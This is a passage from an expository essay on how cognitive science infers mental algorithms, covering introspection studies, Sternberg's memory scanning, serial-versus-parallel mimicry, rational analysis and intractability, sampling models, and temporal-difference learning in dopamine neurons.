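All of this assumes that people can accurately report their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that they often can't. In an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. Everyone in this group said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

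Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said "Tide", students mentioned the box or their mother's laundry, and almost never the word pair. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers, but the number who reported an influence on a given target word bore little relation to the number actually influenced. For one word nobody reported an influence, and for another, more than twice as many people reported an influence as were actually influenced. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would.

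Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the reliability of a spoken report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. In their model, people thinking aloud can report what they are currently attending to with little extra processing, so doing so should hardly disturb the task. If they are asked for reasons, or for information they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, which may be wrong. Asking about their general methods after a long series of trials causes a similar problem, because by then they have forgotten the details.

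They also proposed treating a report as data for a theory to explain, with no special authority. Someone who merely agrees that they used subgoals could have said so without remembering any, but if they immediately name specific subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence, memory is the only likely source. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) supports the advice about timing, since reports during a decision generally gave more insight into its steps than reports afterwards.

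I think Ericsson and Simon's defense of the puzzle transcript succeeds, because the solver was voicing his current results and nobody asked him to explain them. But another of Nisbett and Wilson's points still applies to it. An acquaintance of theirs said he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was reporting an intermediate result, which doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname. Similarly, the puzzle solver reports that T is zero but not how he got 10 from 5 + 5. Transcripts can show the order of results that take seconds to reach, but we have to infer faster steps from other kinds of evidence.

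### Timing a search through memory

Sternberg (1966) studied one of these fast steps in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*. Eight students saw lists of one to six digits, each digit for 1.2 seconds. About two seconds later a test digit appeared, and the student pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it hadn't. The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so nearly all the evidence came from their response times.

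Average response time rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each digit in the list, and a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. In a second experiment, six students used the same set of one, two or four digits for many trials in a row, and the slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit. Corbin and Marquer's *Effect of a Simple Experimental Control* cites a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds per item from Sternberg's 1975 review.

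Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with one list item at a time, taking about 38 milliseconds per comparison on average. If they made all the comparisons at once, and all of them ended together, the length of the list wouldn't affect response time. The line's starting height, 397 milliseconds in the first experiment, is the time taken by steps that don't depend on the list's length, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever.

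He then asked whether the search stops when it finds a match. For a "no", it has to check all *s* digits. For a "yes", a search that stops at the match checks (*s* + 1)/2 digits on average, or 3.5 in a list of six. If the search stops this way, response times for "yes" should rise half as steeply, by about 19 milliseconds per digit. In the second experiment, however, the two slopes differed by only 1.6 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3.0. In the first experiment, they differed by 9.6, mainly because "yes" responses were unusually fast for lists of one digit. For lists of two to six, the difference was 3.1, with a standard error of 3.2. Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive: it continues to the end of the list even after a match.

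Comparing all the digits before checking for a match could save time if the check is slow. Suppose a check takes 100 milliseconds and can't overlap with a 38-millisecond comparison. A search that checks after each of an average of 3.5 comparisons takes 3.5 × 138 = 483 milliseconds, while one that compares all six digits and checks once takes 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 milliseconds.

Sternberg's students said that they silently repeated the digits. The memory scan runs at 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times faster than anyone can silently name them, so Sternberg treated the repetition as a separate process that keeps the list in memory. The students' reports may have been accurate without containing any information about the scan.

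In 1969 Sternberg turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure, the additive-factors method. It assumes that a task consists of successive stages, so the average response time is the sum of their average durations. The experimenter changes two things about the task. If the changes affect different stages, their effects on the average response time should add up. If the effect of one change depends on the other, both probably affect the same stage.

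Suppose that blurring the test digit adds 70 milliseconds to the response time when the list has two digits. If the blur only delays an early stage that cleans up the image, it should also add 70 milliseconds when the list has four. If the blurred image goes straight into the comparisons and slows each by 35 milliseconds, the delay should grow to 140 milliseconds. In Sternberg's experiments with degraded digits, the delay for practised people was mostly the same regardless of list length, which suggests that they clean up the digit before comparing it with the list. Sternberg eventually proposed four stages: encoding the test digit, comparing it with the list, deciding between yes and no, and organising the response.

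Additive effects don't prove that processing happens in separate stages, though. James McClelland showed in 1979 that processes that all run at once, each continuously passing partial results to the next, can also produce nearly additive effects.

### Turning objects in the mind

In a 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler used response times to study mental images. People saw two line drawings of objects made of cubes and decided whether the drawings showed the same object from different angles or mirror images. The objects could differ by a rotation in the plane of the page or in depth. Marr wrote in August 1976 that response time increased linearly with the angle between the objects in three dimensions, not with the angle between the two flat pictures. It increased by about one second for every 60 degrees.

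Shepard and Metzler inferred that people imagine one object turning until it lines up with the other. This requires the imagined object to pass through the angles in between at a steady rate, which Lynn Cooper tested in 1976. She first measured how fast each person mentally rotated a flat shape. She then asked them to imagine the shape turning, and showed a test shape at the angle their image should have reached by then. They responded about equally fast however far the image had turned. When the test shape appeared at another angle, they took longer the further it was from the expected one. Cooper thus used a proposed intermediate state to predict a result that Shepard and Metzler had not measured.

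Marr thought these findings important but complained that such work described people's behaviour without explaining it, because it didn't identify the problem the visual system was solving or show why rotation would be a good way to solve it. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a theory of vision, but the experiment still rules out any procedure whose time depends only on the two flat pictures.

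### When a parallel process looks serial

Sternberg's straight line could come from either serial or parallel comparisons. James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, proved in the early 1970s that certain parallel processes predict exactly the same response times as making one comparison after another.

Suppose a person can do comparisons at a total rate *v*. A serial process applies the full rate to one item at a time. If the finishing times are exponential, each item takes 1/*v* on average, and *n* items take *n*/*v*. Exponential finishing times are memoryless, meaning that an unfinished item is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has been processed.

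The parallel process starts all the items together and shares *v* equally among those still unfinished. With four items, each runs at rate *v*/4. The first of several exponential processes to finish does so at their combined rate, here 4 × *v*/4 = *v*, so the average wait is 1/*v*. Three items remain, and each now runs at *v*/3. Their combined rate is again *v*, and the next one finishes after another 1/*v* on average. The same happens with two items and then with one:

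1/*v* + 1/*v* + 1/*v* + 1/*v* = 4/*v*

At 38 milliseconds per item, both processes take 152 milliseconds on average. The whole distribution of response times is also identical, because in both cases the total is a sum of four independent exponential waits at rate *v*. More trials of the same kind would therefore never distinguish the two. If the parallel process finishes all its comparisons before answering, it also produces equal slopes for "yes" and "no".

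Sternberg had considered parallel comparisons in 1966 and calculated how steeply response times could rise at most if the comparison times were independent. His students' response times rose more steeply. But the comparison times here are not independent, since each item that finishes speeds up the rest. The table gives the average time to finish all the items, in units of 1/*v*, for the two equivalent processes and two other parallel ones.

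| Items | Serial | Parallel, capacity shared among unfinished items | Parallel, every item at full rate *v* | Parallel, every item keeps its first share *v*/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 8.33 |

Sternberg's data count against the process in the fourth column, whose times level off, and the one in the last column, whose times would curve upwards. So the experiment rules out some parallel processes, but it can't distinguish the serial process from the parallel one that shares its capacity among items.

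Townsend and his colleagues developed factorial designs in which the experimenter uses two items and makes each one easy or hard independently, for example by changing its brightness. The experimenter then calculates the interaction contrast, which is the response time with both items hard, minus the two times with only one hard, plus the time with both easy. It is zero if the two delays add up.

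Suppose an easy item takes 30 milliseconds on average at full capacity and a hard one takes 60, with times again exponentially distributed. The serial process is equally likely to start with either item.

| When the person can answer | Process | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After both items | Serial | 60 | 90 | 120 | 0 |
| | Parallel, each at full rate | 45 | 70 | 90 | −5 |
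| | Parallel, capacity shared | 60 | 90 | 120 | 0 |
| After either item | Serial | 30 | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| | Parallel, each at full rate | 15 | 20 | 30 | +5 |
| | Parallel, capacity shared | 30 | 40 | 60 | +10 |

When a person needs both items to answer, the design separates the serial process from the ordinary parallel one, but capacity sharing still gives exactly the same result as the serial process, because finishing both items takes the same total work in any order. When either item is enough for an answer, as when both are targets and the person only has to report seeing one, the contrast separates all three. This depends on each change in brightness affecting only the item that was changed. If people always started with the brighter item, for example, the serial process would no longer predict a contrast of zero.

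In 2004 Townsend and Mario Fifić used a factorial design on memory search and found that some people appeared to search serially and others in parallel, partly depending on the delay before the test item. Averages over a group can hide such differences. Sternberg had estimated that individual slopes varied with a standard deviation of 8 milliseconds. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, his 2016 review of the evidence concluded that his original account, a serial, exhaustive search, remains the best explanation.

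Errors can be ambiguous in the same way, and well-chosen problems can help resolve the ambiguity. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued in 1978 that many of children's subtraction errors come from consistently following a faulty procedure. One fault is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and another is to borrow ten without reducing the next column. Either fault gives 25 for 52 − 37, because the units digit is 7 − 2 = 5 with the first and 12 − 7 = 5 with the second, and the tens digit is 5 − 3 = 2 with both. But on 52 − 38, the first gives 26 and the second gives 24. A teacher who had thought of both faults could set the second problem to tell them apart, while one who had thought of only the first would take every 25 as confirmation of it.

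### Trading representation against process

Townsend's result concerns the order of steps. In 1978 John Anderson, then at Yale, made a broader argument about representations. Psychologists were arguing over whether mental images are stored like pictures or as lists of statements, and Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not settle it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Behavioural experiments show stimuli, responses and times. Nobody observes a representation directly, so an experiment can only test a representation together with the processes that use it.
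2. Take any theory that fits the data. It encodes a stimulus in a representation *R*, changes it by an operation *T*, and produces a response from the result.
3. Choose another representation *R*\* that preserves the same distinctions between stimuli. There is then a translation *f* that turns each state of *R* into one state of *R*\*, and *f*⁻¹ reverses it.
4. Give the new theory the operation *T*\* = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹, which translates a state back into *R*, applies *T* and translates the result into *R*\*. If it also translates back before responding, it gives the same response to every stimulus.
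5. If we are free to decide how long the new operations take, the response times can match as well.

The conclusion is that any behaviour one representation can explain, the other can explain with suitable processes.

For example, two theories of mental rotation fit Cooper's experiment equally well. In one, the mind stores a flat shape as a picture and turns it one degree at a time. In the other, it stores the coordinates of the shape's corners and calculates new ones for each degree, so that a corner at (10, 0) first moves to about (9.998, 0.175). Both theories take 80 steps to turn the shape by 80 degrees and pass through the same angles.

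Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979. Hayes-Roth attacked the fourth and fifth steps. The imitating theory has to translate, run the original operation and translate again, all of which takes computation. The proof shows that such a process exists mathematically, but not that a system with limited speed and memory could carry it out in the same time. If we have independent reasons to limit the basic operations, the two theories can make different predictions.

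Pylyshyn objected that Anderson had asked too little of a theory. In physics as much as in psychology, some theory can always be adjusted to fit any set of results, so scientists choose between theories by how much they explain with few special assumptions. The coordinate theory could turn a shape by 80 degrees in a single calculation, so it needs an added rule that the shape turns one degree at a time. The picture theory needs a similar rule, because a picture stored in memory, unlike a physical object, doesn't have to pass through the angles in between. Pylyshyn suspected that people simulate gradual turning because they know how real objects turn. He also reported in 1979 that the rate of rotation changed with the figure and with the comparison people had to make, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a whole image turns rigidly at a fixed speed.

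I find Anderson's proof convincing within its limits, but its force depends on the fifth step. If the theorist can choose new operations and new speeds for every experiment, response times provide almost no evidence about the representation. Fewer imitations remain possible as other evidence fixes more of these choices in advance.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn set a stricter standard by requiring a model to be strongly equivalent to the person, meaning that both carry out the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. The functional architecture is the set of basic operations that the system doesn't build from simpler steps of thought, such as fetching an item from memory or comparing two symbols. Dawson also uses "strong equivalence" in this sense, which is the stricter of the term's two senses.

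Pylyshyn proposed two ways to check a model of a person's mental processing. The first, which he called complexity equivalence, is whether the number of basic steps in the model rises and falls with the person's response times as the problem changes. The second is whether a person's beliefs or goals can change how an operation works. If they can, the operation is "cognitively penetrable" and must be a product of reasoning, not part of the fixed architecture. For example, if people mentally rotated an image faster after being told that the object was light, the speed of rotation would reflect what they know about objects.

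These checks make imitation harder, but the reasoning is still circular. To count steps, we have to know which operations are basic, and much of the evidence for that comes from the same kinds of response times. Anderson thought physiological evidence might eventually help. For trained networks, we know the basic arithmetic from the start, but different explanations can still fit the same network.

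Behavioural data are good for eliminating candidate algorithms, provided that the investigator has written the candidates down and chosen tasks for which they predict different results. Sternberg's response times count strongly against the idea that people compare all the digits at once and independently, and against a steady one-at-a-time search that stops at a match. They don't settle whether people compare the digits one at a time or all at once with capacity shared among them, or whether people remember a digit as a sound, a shape or something more abstract.

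## Turning an ideal solution into a procedure that can be carried out

John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone can't settle how the mind represents things. He later proposed rational analysis, which predicts behaviour from the best solution to a task, given the goal and the statistics of the environment. It doesn't require knowing what representations or procedure the mind uses. To get a candidate algorithm, someone still has to work out how a person with limited time and memory could come close to the ideal solution.

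### The odds of needing a memory

Anderson's method has six steps, which apply to memory like this:

1. Specify the goal. Memory should give the quickest access to whatever a person is most likely to need now.
2. Model the environment. Here the investigator needs to know how the past use of a piece of information predicts when it will be needed again.
3. Assume as little as possible about computational limits. Considering each memory has a cost *C*, and finding the right one brings a gain *G*.
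4. Derive the best behaviour. If *p* is the probability that a memory is needed, the system should start with the highest *p* and stop when *C* > *pG*. If the gain is worth 100 times the cost, it should stop once *p* falls below 1%.
5. Compare the prediction with data on human memory.
6. Revise the analysis and repeat.

Anderson's 1989 version based its model of the environment on library loans and computer files. Herbert Simon objected that the predictions depended on extra assumptions in the model. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler replaced that model with counts from two years of *New York Times* headlines, parents' speech to children, and the senders of nearly five years of Anderson's email.

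They looked at 100 days of headlines at a time and asked which words appeared on day 101. A word that had appeared on 20 of the 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing on day 101. The odds also fell as a power function of the time since a word last appeared, so each doubling of that time cut the odds by the same proportion. The exponent was 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email, which works out to a cut of roughly 40 to 44% per doubling.

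Human forgetting has a similar shape. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published measurements of how much effort he saved when relearning lists of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. A power function fits his savings well, while an exponential function, which falls by the same proportion every hour, fits badly. But Ebbinghaus's exponent was only 0.126, so his savings fell by about 8% with each doubling of the delay. The agreement is looser than it first appears, because Anderson and Schooler expected the shapes to match but not the exponents, which the step from need to performance can change.

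The spacing effect is a more demanding test. In a 1976 experiment by Arthur Glenberg, people studied word pairs twice. They remembered more on an early test if the two study sessions had been close together, but more on a much later test if the sessions had been far apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same reversal in all three sources among items that had occurred exactly twice. Two headlines in one week, long ago, probably belong to a story that is over, while two headlines a month apart suggest a subject that keeps coming back.

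None of this identifies an algorithm. With suitable settings, the same forgetting curve could come from memories weakening steadily, newer memories interfering with older ones, or the brain storing dates and calculating the odds. Anderson and Schooler said that their analysis did not commit them to any mechanism of retrieval. Step 4 sounds like a search through memories one at a time, but they noted that equivalent parallel processes exist and preferred one of those.

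### When the ideal answer takes too long

Many later rational analyses use Bayesian inference. The system starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. Suppose a driver thinks the bridge and the tunnel are equally likely to be the faster route. She then hears a traffic report that had a 28% chance of being broadcast if the bridge is faster and a 12% chance if the tunnel is. The products are 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.2, gives a posterior of 0.7 for the bridge and 0.3 for the tunnel.

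Bayesian inference is easy with two hypotheses. But 60 yes-or-no hypotheses can be true or false in about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 36 years to check them all. A large number of combinations doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since people solve DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT without trying every assignment of digits to letters. But computer scientists have proved that many versions of Bayesian inference are NP-hard. Every known method that solves all cases of an NP-hard problem takes explosively more time as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

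Assuming that the brain only approximates the answer does not by itself make the problem tractable. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij) shows this for the task of finding the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses given some observations. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least some fixed value between 0 and 1. According to *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016), probabilities in Bayesian networks are in general intractable to approximate by sampling as well as to compute exactly.

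Some cognitive scientists reply that people don't perform the ideal calculation but only behave as if they did. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) examined five ways of understanding "as if" and concluded that none avoids the problem. A person who gives the ideal answer in every case must still get it somehow in the time available. If people use a quick heuristic that gives different answers, then the description of what they compute was wrong. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) therefore recommended changing the description of the task instead of attaching a heuristic to a task that nobody could carry out.

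Investigators can use tractability to test a computational-level theory before proposing an algorithm. They check whether any algorithm could compute the proposed function in a realistic time. If none could, the task description needs to change.

The filter has to account for NP-hardness being about the worst cases. Programs for approximate inference often run quickly, but according to Kwisthout and colleagues, they do so only on some kinds of input. The modeller can address this by specifying which kinds. For example, finding the most probable combination of hypotheses is tractable if the dependencies between them form a network close enough to a simple branching tree. The modeller then has to show that the inputs people deal with have this structure.

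A problem is usually called tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argued that this standard may exclude correct theories. She proposed allowing faster growth as long as it is confined to some feature of the input that stays small. For example, an algorithm that takes 2*ᵏ* × *n* steps needs about a million when *n* is 1,000 and *k* is 10, which is manageable, but it would be impractical if *k* grew along with *n*. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases where this looser standard works better than the usual one, and a case in social reasoning where what people find difficult is unrelated to computational complexity. Meeting either standard shows only that some fast enough algorithm exists.

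### Learning categories with one guess

Resource-rational analysis includes limits on time and computation in its definition of the ideal solution from the start. It predicts the procedure a system would use if it made the best use of those limited resources, so the investigator has to say which operations are available and how much time and computation each one takes.

Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, suggested looking for such procedures in statistics and computer science, where people have long needed to approximate Bayesian inference. They called the results rational process models. These algorithms approach the ideal answer as their resources increase without limit, and the characteristic errors they make with few resources can be compared with human errors.

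The test case was Anderson's model of category learning, in which people sort objects into clusters and use the clusters to predict an object's label or other features. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten objects into clusters, and the ideal learner would have to weigh all of them. Anderson had therefore used a shortcut in which the model assigns each new object to the most probable cluster and never reassigns it.

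Suppose three objects have arrived, two in cluster A and one in cluster B. With the model's coupling parameter set to 0.5, the prior probabilities for the fourth object are 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.25 for a new cluster. Its features have probability 0.1 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.2 in a new cluster. Multiplying the priors by these probabilities and rescaling gives 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for a new cluster, so Anderson's algorithm always chooses B.

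A particle filter chooses at random in proportion to these probabilities, so it picks B half the time. Each "particle" is one complete way of dividing up the objects seen so far. A filter with many particles keeps many divisions at once, drops those that become improbable and copies the more probable ones. A filter with a single particle keeps only one division and can't revisit its earlier choices.

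The order in which objects arrive affects how people group them, but not how the ideal model does. In an experiment by Anderson and Michael Matessa, 40 people saw 16 objects in one of two orders, each of which drew attention to a different pair of features early on. When they later sorted the objects into two groups, 25 (62.5%) used a feature that their order had emphasised. Anderson's algorithm did so every time, a filter with 100 particles did so 52% of the time, and a filter with one particle did so 63% of the time.

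With only 40 people, the standard error is nearly 8 percentage points, so the close match between 62.5% and 63% is weaker evidence than it looks. The result is strong evidence against Anderson's algorithm but only weak evidence against the filter with 100 particles.

Better evidence comes from how individuals learn exceptions. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda taught people two categories, each with one member that looked as if it belonged to the other. Many people got these exceptions wrong at first and right later. With its best settings, Anderson's algorithm shows this change when its runs are averaged, but not within a single run. In samples of 100 runs, the cluster an exception first joined perfectly predicted where the algorithm put it later. The single-particle filter can put the next copy of the exception in a new cluster, and it then tends to classify the exception correctly. This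 switch comes at different times in different runs, as it does in different people. The filter also fitted the data better than Anderson's algorithm at all 80 parameter settings Sanborn and colleagues tried.

Anderson's algorithm did better on an older experiment that his model already explained well. Its predictions correlated 0.95 with people's ratings, against 0.90 for the particle filter with a single particle. Sanborn and colleagues also considered Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly reassigns one object while holding the rest fixed. It needs all the objects from the start, so it is better suited to a task where people sort a table full of pictures than to one where they see the pictures one at a time.

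### How many samples to take

A sample is one possibility drawn at random, with more probable possibilities drawn more often. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) noticed in *One and Done?* that people's average answers often match Bayesian predictions while individual answers don't. In one category-learning task, the proportion of people who put each new item in a category matched the Bayesian average over all the possible rules. But this match came from averaging over people. Each person's pattern of answers across seven items looked as if they had sampled one rule, or a few, and stuck with it.

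Vul and colleagues asked whether using so few samples could be sensible. If the driver with a posterior of 0.7 for the bridge imagines one possible state of the traffic, it favours the bridge with probability 0.7. If she imagines three and goes with the majority, she picks the bridge with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. With five samples, this rises to 0.837.

The tunnel is still faster 30% of the time, so even if she knew the full posterior and always picked the route that is more likely to be faster, she would be right only 70% of the time. With one sample, she is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The table assumes a long series of such choices, in which each response takes one second and each sample adds a tenth of a second.

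| Samples per choice | Chance of picking the likelier option | Chance of being right | Right answers in 1,000 seconds | Right minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 527 | 145 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.614 | 472 | 175 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.635 | 423 | 180 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, one sample is best, because taking more samples leaves time for fewer choices. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, five samples are slightly better than three and clearly better than one. Extra samples help most when the posterior is near 0.7, though. When Vul and colleagues averaged over all posteriors between 0.5 and 1, one sample was best whenever a response took less than about ten times as long as a sample, even with that penalty. More flexible stopping rules, such as sampling until one option leads by a set number, hardly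 changed how many samples were worth taking.

Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei argued in 2008 that a person who uses two samples is doing something qualitatively different from Bayesian inference. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational?*, likewise denies that the mind can be viewed as approximating Bayesian rationality. For someone looking for an algorithm, whether the process is called Bayesian matters less than whether people draw samples, and how many.

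Relying on a few samples is risky when rare events matter. If an action carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, ten samples drawn at the true probabilities will miss the disaster 99% of the time. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that an apparent flaw in reasoning, the tendency for extreme events to come to mind too easily, results from using limited time efficiently. A person who samples extreme outcomes more often than they occur is less likely to overlook them, but the final judgement will be somewhat biased.

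But working out the best use of limited resources can itself be an intractable problem, and the person can't be expected to solve it before every decision. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) points out that resource-rationality relies on evolution to produce the efficient procedure, which shifts the difficulty to evolution.

### Can these models fit anything?

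Suppose people choose the likelier option 78% of the time. Three samples from a posterior of 0.7 would explain this, and so would a single sample from a posterior of 0.78. A modeller free to choose both the posterior and the number of samples can fit almost any percentage above 50.

Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued more broadly in 2011 that Bayesian models of cognition were largely unconstrained, because modellers ignored much of the evidence about mental processes and seldom measured the environments they assumed. They added that it was often unclear which parts of a model were claims about the mind and which only made the calculation possible. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many of the models "just-so stories". They said that modellers adjusted priors and payoffs after seeing the data, and rarely checked whether a non-Bayesian model would do as well.

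Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied that Bayesian inference is a framework for building models, and that although no single experiment can refute the framework, each model built within it makes predictions that can fail. They are right, but this answers the complaint only for models whose ingredients are fixed before the test. Anderson and Schooler did well by this standard because they got the shape of their curves by counting headlines and emails, and the counts could not be adjusted to fit Ebbinghaus's results. The time or effort needed to draw a sample is usually much less certain.

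Another check is to compare a rational model with a rival mechanism. Jones and Love, working with Yasuaki Sakamoto, had earlier studied how people learn the variability within a category. Their mechanistic model slightly adjusted its estimates of each category's average and spread after every new example, in response to its error. It predicted a specific effect of example order that the rational analysis gave no reason to expect, and their experiments confirmed it. A rational process model could probably have accommodated the effect afterwards, but the proposed mechanism led them to look for it.

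### Looking for samples in the brain

Neural recordings could provide an independent check, because the main accounts of how neurons represent uncertainty describe their activity differently. On the sampling account, a group of neurons represents one possibility at a time and spends time on each in proportion to its probability. If the driver's neurons worked this way, they would represent the bridge as faster about 70% of the time. The main rival is the probabilistic population code, which Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Pouget proposed in 2006. In this code, activity across the whole group represents all the probabilities at once, and the brain can combine two independent sources of evidence by adding up the activity each one causes.

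Pietro Berkes and colleagues tested a prediction of the sampling account in 2011. In a well-adapted brain, the posteriors for many natural scenes should average to the prior. With no visual input, neurons should sample from the prior, so their activity in the dark should resemble their average activity during natural scenes. In the visual cortex of ferrets, these two kinds of activity became more alike as the animals grew up, and adult activity in the dark resembled the response to natural films more than the response to artificial patterns.

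Michael Okun and colleagues showed in 2012 that such a resemblance could have a simpler cause. In recordings from rats and cats, the patterns depended mostly on how the firing of the whole population rose and fell, and simulated networks with fixed random connections behaved similarly. Mimicry can therefore occur in neural data too, since two sets of recordings can look alike just because their overall activity fluctuates alike, even if the neurons have learned nothing about natural scenes.

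In 2020, Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys that had to classify the orientation of striped patterns, and estimated from the neurons' activity how uncertain the orientation was on each trial. These estimates helped predict the monkeys' choices even when the contrast of the pattern stayed the same. So the neurons' activity carries information about the uncertainty on each trial, and the monkeys' decisions vary with it. This is what we would expect from a population code, but sampling can explain it too. Sabyasachi Shivkumar and colleagues had shown in 2018 that if neurons sample the small features that make up an image, an experimenter who uses their activity to estimate the orientation of the whole pattern will find what looks like a population code.

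## Borrowing an algorithm from engineering: reward learning and decisions

Sanborn and colleagues took their candidate algorithms from statistics and computer science. Two famous proposals in neuroscience also use algorithms from outside the field. One is that dopamine neurons carry out part of temporal-difference learning, a method for training computer programs to predict rewards. The other is that people and monkeys choose between two options by a process much like a statistical test that Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies.

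The mathematics of a borrowed algorithm is already worked out, so an investigator can calculate the quantities it must compute at each moment. The best ones to look for are those that rival algorithms wouldn't need. After finding such a quantity in the brain on single trials, the investigator can disturb it and check whether behaviour changes as it should if the brain uses the algorithm. Early recordings fitted the proposals for both reward learning and decisions remarkably well, and the serious disputes began with later experiments that took these tests further.

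### A prediction error at every moment

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. It estimates the value *V* of each moment, meaning the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. The obvious way to correct an estimate is to wait until all the rewards have arrived. Temporal-difference learning instead compares each estimate with the next one, using the prediction error

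δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

*r* is the reward received during the step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future reward. After each step, the algorithm adds a fraction of δ to *V*(now).

Suppose a light comes on, a short wait follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the moment before it always has a value of 0. With γ = 0.9, the value settles at 0.9 for the light and 1 for the wait. The errors are then:

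| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, juice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Wait begins | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Juice is due | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The error reaches the light gradually. If each correction is half the error, the first drop of juice raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to wait has an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises the value of the light to 0.225. The light itself first produces an error, of about 0.2, on the third trial.

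### The same pattern in dopamine neurons

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared these errors with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The monkeys learned to touch a lever when a light came on to get juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come when it was due, their firing dropped below its normal rate at that time.

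This combination rules out several simpler ideas. A neuron that signalled juice would have kept responding to it, and one that signalled value would have stayed active throughout the wait. The Rescorla-Wagner model, an older theory of learning, also uses prediction errors, but it treats each trial as a single event, so it has no error when the light comes on. The responses also depended on exactly when the juice arrived. When experimenters delivered it half a second early or late, the burst at the juice came back, and the dip at the usual time appeared only when the juice was late.

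Sutton and Barto had based their algorithm partly on how animals learn, so its agreement with well-known facts about conditioning was not an independent test. The model also needed a record of how long ago the light had come on. Schultz and colleagues gave the light a separate adjustable weight for every time step after its onset, but they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of such intervals. Later arguments were often about this part of the model.

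### Turning dopamine neurons on and off

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) points out that recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning. To test whether it does, experimenters use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a test based on an effect called blocking. If a rat has already learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns little about the sound. It already expects the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons to create an artificial error in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue. In 2016, Chun Yun Chang and colleagues reported that briefly inhibiting dopamine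 neurons had the effect expected of a negative error.

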